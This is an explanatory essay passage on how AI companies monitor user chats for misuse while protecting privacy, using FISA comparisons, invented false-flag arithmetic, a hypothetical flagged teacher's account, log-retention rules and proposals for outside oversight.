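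### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI company has no equivalent of the FISA Court, which approves the agencies' rules each year and can stop an activity that breaks them.

Unlike people subject to NSA surveillance, though, an AI company's customers can leave. Anthropic changed its 30-day rule within three months after large customers objected. This pressure helps the chemistry teacher less, because she can't tell how many people have read her chats and so has no reason to switch.

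De Mello Barreto (2025) warns in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that a user banned for misuse can move to another company's model, or use several at once to avoid detection.

A competitor that requires less monitoring can also offer a cheaper and simpler product. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store their own logs pay their cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and transfers. They also have to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out.

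Companies also differ on how long to keep logs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of AI providers' controls, OpenAI logs all use of its developer interface by default and keeps those logs for 30 days. Google's Vertex AI platform keeps prompt logs for 90 days when its software flags suspicious activity.

An AI company is also likely to have fewer people to check searches than the FBI and Justice Department, whose lawyers approve and then review about 36 US-person searches per working day. Treasury analysts can use one test for every search because they look only for terrorism, but an AI company's reviewers might see extortion attempts, stolen logins and suicidal teenagers. The company needs a separate standard for each kind of case, because facts that justify opening one chat may be irrelevant to another.

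The biggest difference is that software does most of the reading, so rules for staff cover only a small part of it, though that part is the most likely to embarrass someone. For the rest, the company has to limit what the software looks for and what can happen after it flags something. This may not always reduce accuracy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which software that monitors AI agents often did better when it had less information.

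### False flags in ten million sessions

A second check can remove most of the false flags that a company's software raises. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its first check flags 95 percent of the harmful sessions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A second, slower check runs only on the flagged sessions. Of those, it sends 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones to human reviewers.

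| Invented daily figures | If 100 sessions are harmful | If 10 sessions are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True flags after the first check | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| False flags after the first check | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| True flags that reach people | about 86 | about 9 |
| False flags that reach people | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of flags reaching people that are true | 46% | 8% |

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct after the first check. If each session takes 15 minutes to review, the company would need more than 300 people to review all the flagged sessions at that stage, but six after the second check.

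If harmful use is a tenth as common, reviewers have about 40 percent less to read, but only one in 13 of the sessions they read is harmful. A reviewer who has just cleared twelve innocent people may clear a harmful user out of habit.

The second check might also pass far more than 1 percent of false flags. If both checks use similar AI models, the second could easily make the same mistake about the chemistry lesson as the first. If it passed 10 percent of false flags, people would have to read 1,000 innocent sessions a day.

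The error rate invented for the first check may also be optimistic. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter, which wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of harmless English texts and missed about one in nine harmful ones. At that false-flag rate, the company's first check would raise 130,000 false flags a day. The test included harmless texts that closely resembled harmful ones, so ordinary chats should produce fewer false flags. But misuse is very rare in the invented example. Even if one text in a hundred were harmful, only 18 to 36 percent of the filter's flags would be correct in the three categories where it raised any false alarms.

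*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, had more false flags than its reviewers could handle. At first, clinicians reviewed a conversation if an AI model flagged it in at least one of four runs. The researchers later raised the threshold to three runs. An AI company with too few reviewers will be tempted to raise its threshold too, and may miss more misuse as a result.

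Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for missed cases. When reviewers find no missed cases in a random sample of *n*, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.5 percent for a sample of 600. This doesn't work well for rare misuse, because showing that the software missed fewer than one harmful session per 100,000 would require people to read about 300,000 sessions, nearly all of them innocent. The company could plant test attacks instead, but these would test the software only against the kinds of attack its staff had thought of.

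People who use a model heavily are also more likely to be falsely flagged. If each session's risk is independent, someone with 300 harmless sessions a month would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one false flag from the first check, and a 0.3 percent chance of a false flag reaching a human reviewer.

The company should therefore not keep a session longer just because the first check flagged it. If it kept every flagged session for two years, it would accumulate about 7.4 million, 99 percent of them innocent. If it kept only the sessions that reviewers confirmed as harmful, it would have about 62,000.

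### One flagged account

The same company could combine the rules that worked best elsewhere. The details here are invented too.

Between March 1 and March 20, the chemistry teacher asks nine questions about toxic gases for a unit on industrial accidents. The software connects the nine sessions and flags her account for possible chemical weapons work, and the second check confirms the flag.

The reviewer can open only those nine sessions, not the teacher's other chats, which are about her mortgage and a sick parent. The system also records which software version raised the flag, so that staff can find that version's other flags if it turns out to be faulty.

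Before opening the sessions, the reviewer writes down what the flag suggests and what would confirm or rule it out. Opening them doesn't need a second person's approval, because the reviewer can see only what the software connected. To open anything else from her account, the reviewer would have to cite specific facts from the nine sessions and get approval from a privacy lawyer outside the safety team. The software would then open only the approved dates, and the approval would expire after a week, whereas FBI approvals can last 180 days. If somebody's life was in danger, the reviewer could go ahead without prior approval, and the lawyer would check the decision the next working day.

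**What the company logs.** The system records who opened which sessions, when and why, who approved or refused further access, and what the reviewer decided. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, for logging similar details about security-critical actions. The access log should not contain any chat text, because that copy would outlast the original.

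The reviewers also need to trust the records they read. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most AI agents keep simple log files that malicious add-ons can overwrite. It recommends storage that reveals tampering, with limits on what goes into the log and who can read it.

**When the company deletes the chats.** The reviewer sees that the teacher asked for worksheets and closes the case. Her sessions return to the ordinary 30-day limit, so the first disappears on March 31 and the last on April 19. Her account number stays in the access log for a year, but only auditors can see it, so a later reviewer won't start out suspicious of her. If the reviewer had confirmed misuse, the company would have kept the nine sessions for a year. The lawyer would have to approve any extension in writing.

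Auditors appointed by a regulator or by customers check every session in which a person opened a chat. At five minutes per session, two auditors could check all 186 sessions a day. They get the access records directly from the storage system, so the safety team doesn't choose which ones they see. They can suspend a type of review that repeatedly goes wrong, which partly makes up for the lack of a court. They also publish the number of sessions opened, requests refused, flags cleared and chats deleted late.

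### A new tool that needs no name

On April 1, an engineer gives reviewers an AI assistant that can answer questions about the logs. A reviewer asks it who might be planning a gas attack, without typing the teacher's name or account number, and her account is third on the list it returns.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* warns that AI models could weaken intelligence agencies' search rules. A model searches by meaning, so it can find a person without anyone entering a term that would trigger the rules for US persons. It might also work out a masked identity from context, or write so many justifications for keeping data that an official's approval means little.

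In 2023, the FISA Court approved the NSA's distinction between processing data and querying it, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the Texas Law Review. In 2024, the court also approved a CIA system that processes messages when they arrive but returns nothing until an analyst runs a proper query. The article argues that courts should look more closely at an automated system if it makes private information visible to people.

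Under that test, the assistant may index the company's chats, but producing a list that includes the teacher's account counts as a search. The NSA's rule suits an AI company better because it would also cover software that suspended her account without showing anyone her chats.

The company's own rules should therefore apply whenever a tool lets staff see information about an account or acts on the account. Recording access at the storage system would also cover tools that nobody had classified as search tools.

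Requiring written reasons for a search is still difficult when the assistant runs it, because the reviewer has no facts about the teacher beforehand. The lawyer could approve the question instead, and the assistant could first return only the number of matching accounts. If 4,000 matched, the reviewer would have to narrow the question before seeing any of them.

### A detective with a warrant

On April 10, a detective investigating a gas attack in the teacher's town gets a warrant for her account. The company has already deleted the questions she asked before March 11.

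The company's legal team retrieves only the account data and dates specified in the warrant. Safety reviewers take no part, so they can't use the warrant as an excuse to look through the user's other chats. The FBI has a similar separation. When a lawyer approves a search of Section 702 data for evidence in a court case, technical staff run the search and pass on the results.

If the company also hands over the access log, the detective will see that a reviewer cleared her. Several questions about toxic gas could look much worse without the explanation.

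Safety reviewers may also get informal requests from officers, especially those they know from an earlier case. Reviewers should send these requests to the legal team, and the company should count them even when it discloses nothing. Otherwise, officers could use informal requests to get around the warrant requirement.

The rules are less clear if a business customer holds the logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

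### A request to train on the logs

The engineers who build the company's safety software want to train it on the chats that reviewers have cleared. This could improve privacy. If training halved the false flags that reached reviewers, they would read about 18,000 fewer innocent sessions a year.

But it would also mean keeping the teacher's questions in a training set after their deletion date, and a model might memorize parts of them. Other teams may then want the logs too. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists many purposes for personal data, including preventing misuse, personalizing the service and estimating a user's age, though this doesn't mean that every team can use the safety logs.

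The company could ask staff to write new examples based on the software's mistakes, such as an invented lesson plan about toxic gas. These would take time to write and might miss some details of real chats, but the company could still delete the teacher's words on schedule. If the engineers needed her actual chats, they could ask her permission. The company would ban other uses of the logs, including advertising and training its general models.

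Records of AI use at work need another restriction, a ban on using them to rank employees. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for recording how coding agents work, notes that transcripts can reveal each developer's costs and how often they have to retry a task, which a manager could use to compare them. The paper proposes banning such rankings, limiting how long employers keep raw transcripts, and collecting them only from developers who agree and can later change their minds. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so the ban is probably more dependable than the consent requirement.

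### Proposals for outside oversight

A company can drop its own rules, so some researchers have proposed laws or outside checks. de Mello Barreto outlines a system in which software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. The law could also:

- ban bulk transfers of chats that the software had not flagged;
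- require companies to delete the data they collect by a set date unless a warrant preserves it;
- stop police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm;
- have independent boards check for mission creep;
- let users sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

The right to sue would let users go to court, but they would first have to find out what happened. The teacher might never learn that a reviewer had opened her chats without a good reason, so the law would also need to require the company to tell her.

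The limit on police use is much stricter than FISA's crime exception, and it would sometimes have terrible consequences. A list confined to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Lawmakers could add mass shootings, but they would then face pressure to add other serious crimes. They would at least have to debate each addition in public.

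A law could instead require companies to keep certain records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks record customers' identities and transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. The court noted that the government still needed legal process to get the records, and that the law covered specific kinds of transaction. De Mello Barreto doubts that this ruling would justify recording everyone's AI chats, which can reveal far more intimate matters than bank records. In 2018 the Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to phone location records even though phone companies held them, so it might protect chats similarly.

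*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes surprise inspections of how companies use their logs and public reports of breaches. Inspectors would also need access to the systems, as a favorable inspection of MI5 in 2014 showed.

Software could do some of the checking continuously. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that turns a privacy policy into rules and checks whether an AI agent follows them as it works. A timer tracks how long the agent has held each piece of data. This could reveal a missed deletion deadline much sooner than a yearly inspection, but the tool would probably not detect a copy that an employee saved elsewhere.

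Other proposals would give outsiders more information about how people use AI. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) wants companies to publish statistics on the use of their systems in areas such as health care and education. It also suggests letting researchers study chat logs through privacy-protecting technology, because direct access could cause serious problems. Removing names may not be enough, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymized or aggregated data.

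*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show when an agent is involved. It discusses versions of these measures that collect different amounts of data, and the risk that they could harm privacy or concentrate power. A company could start with the least intrusive version that gives it the information it needs. For example, a website trying to block a misbehaving agent may need only the agent's identifier, not a transcript of everything the agent has done.

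Strict rules might also push companies toward products they can't monitor. de Mello Barreto raises the possibility of models that run on a user's own device, or encryption that lets a company process a chat without being able to read it. Either would protect the teacher's questions from reviewers, detectives and engineers, but the company would also have no logs to search for an extortionist.
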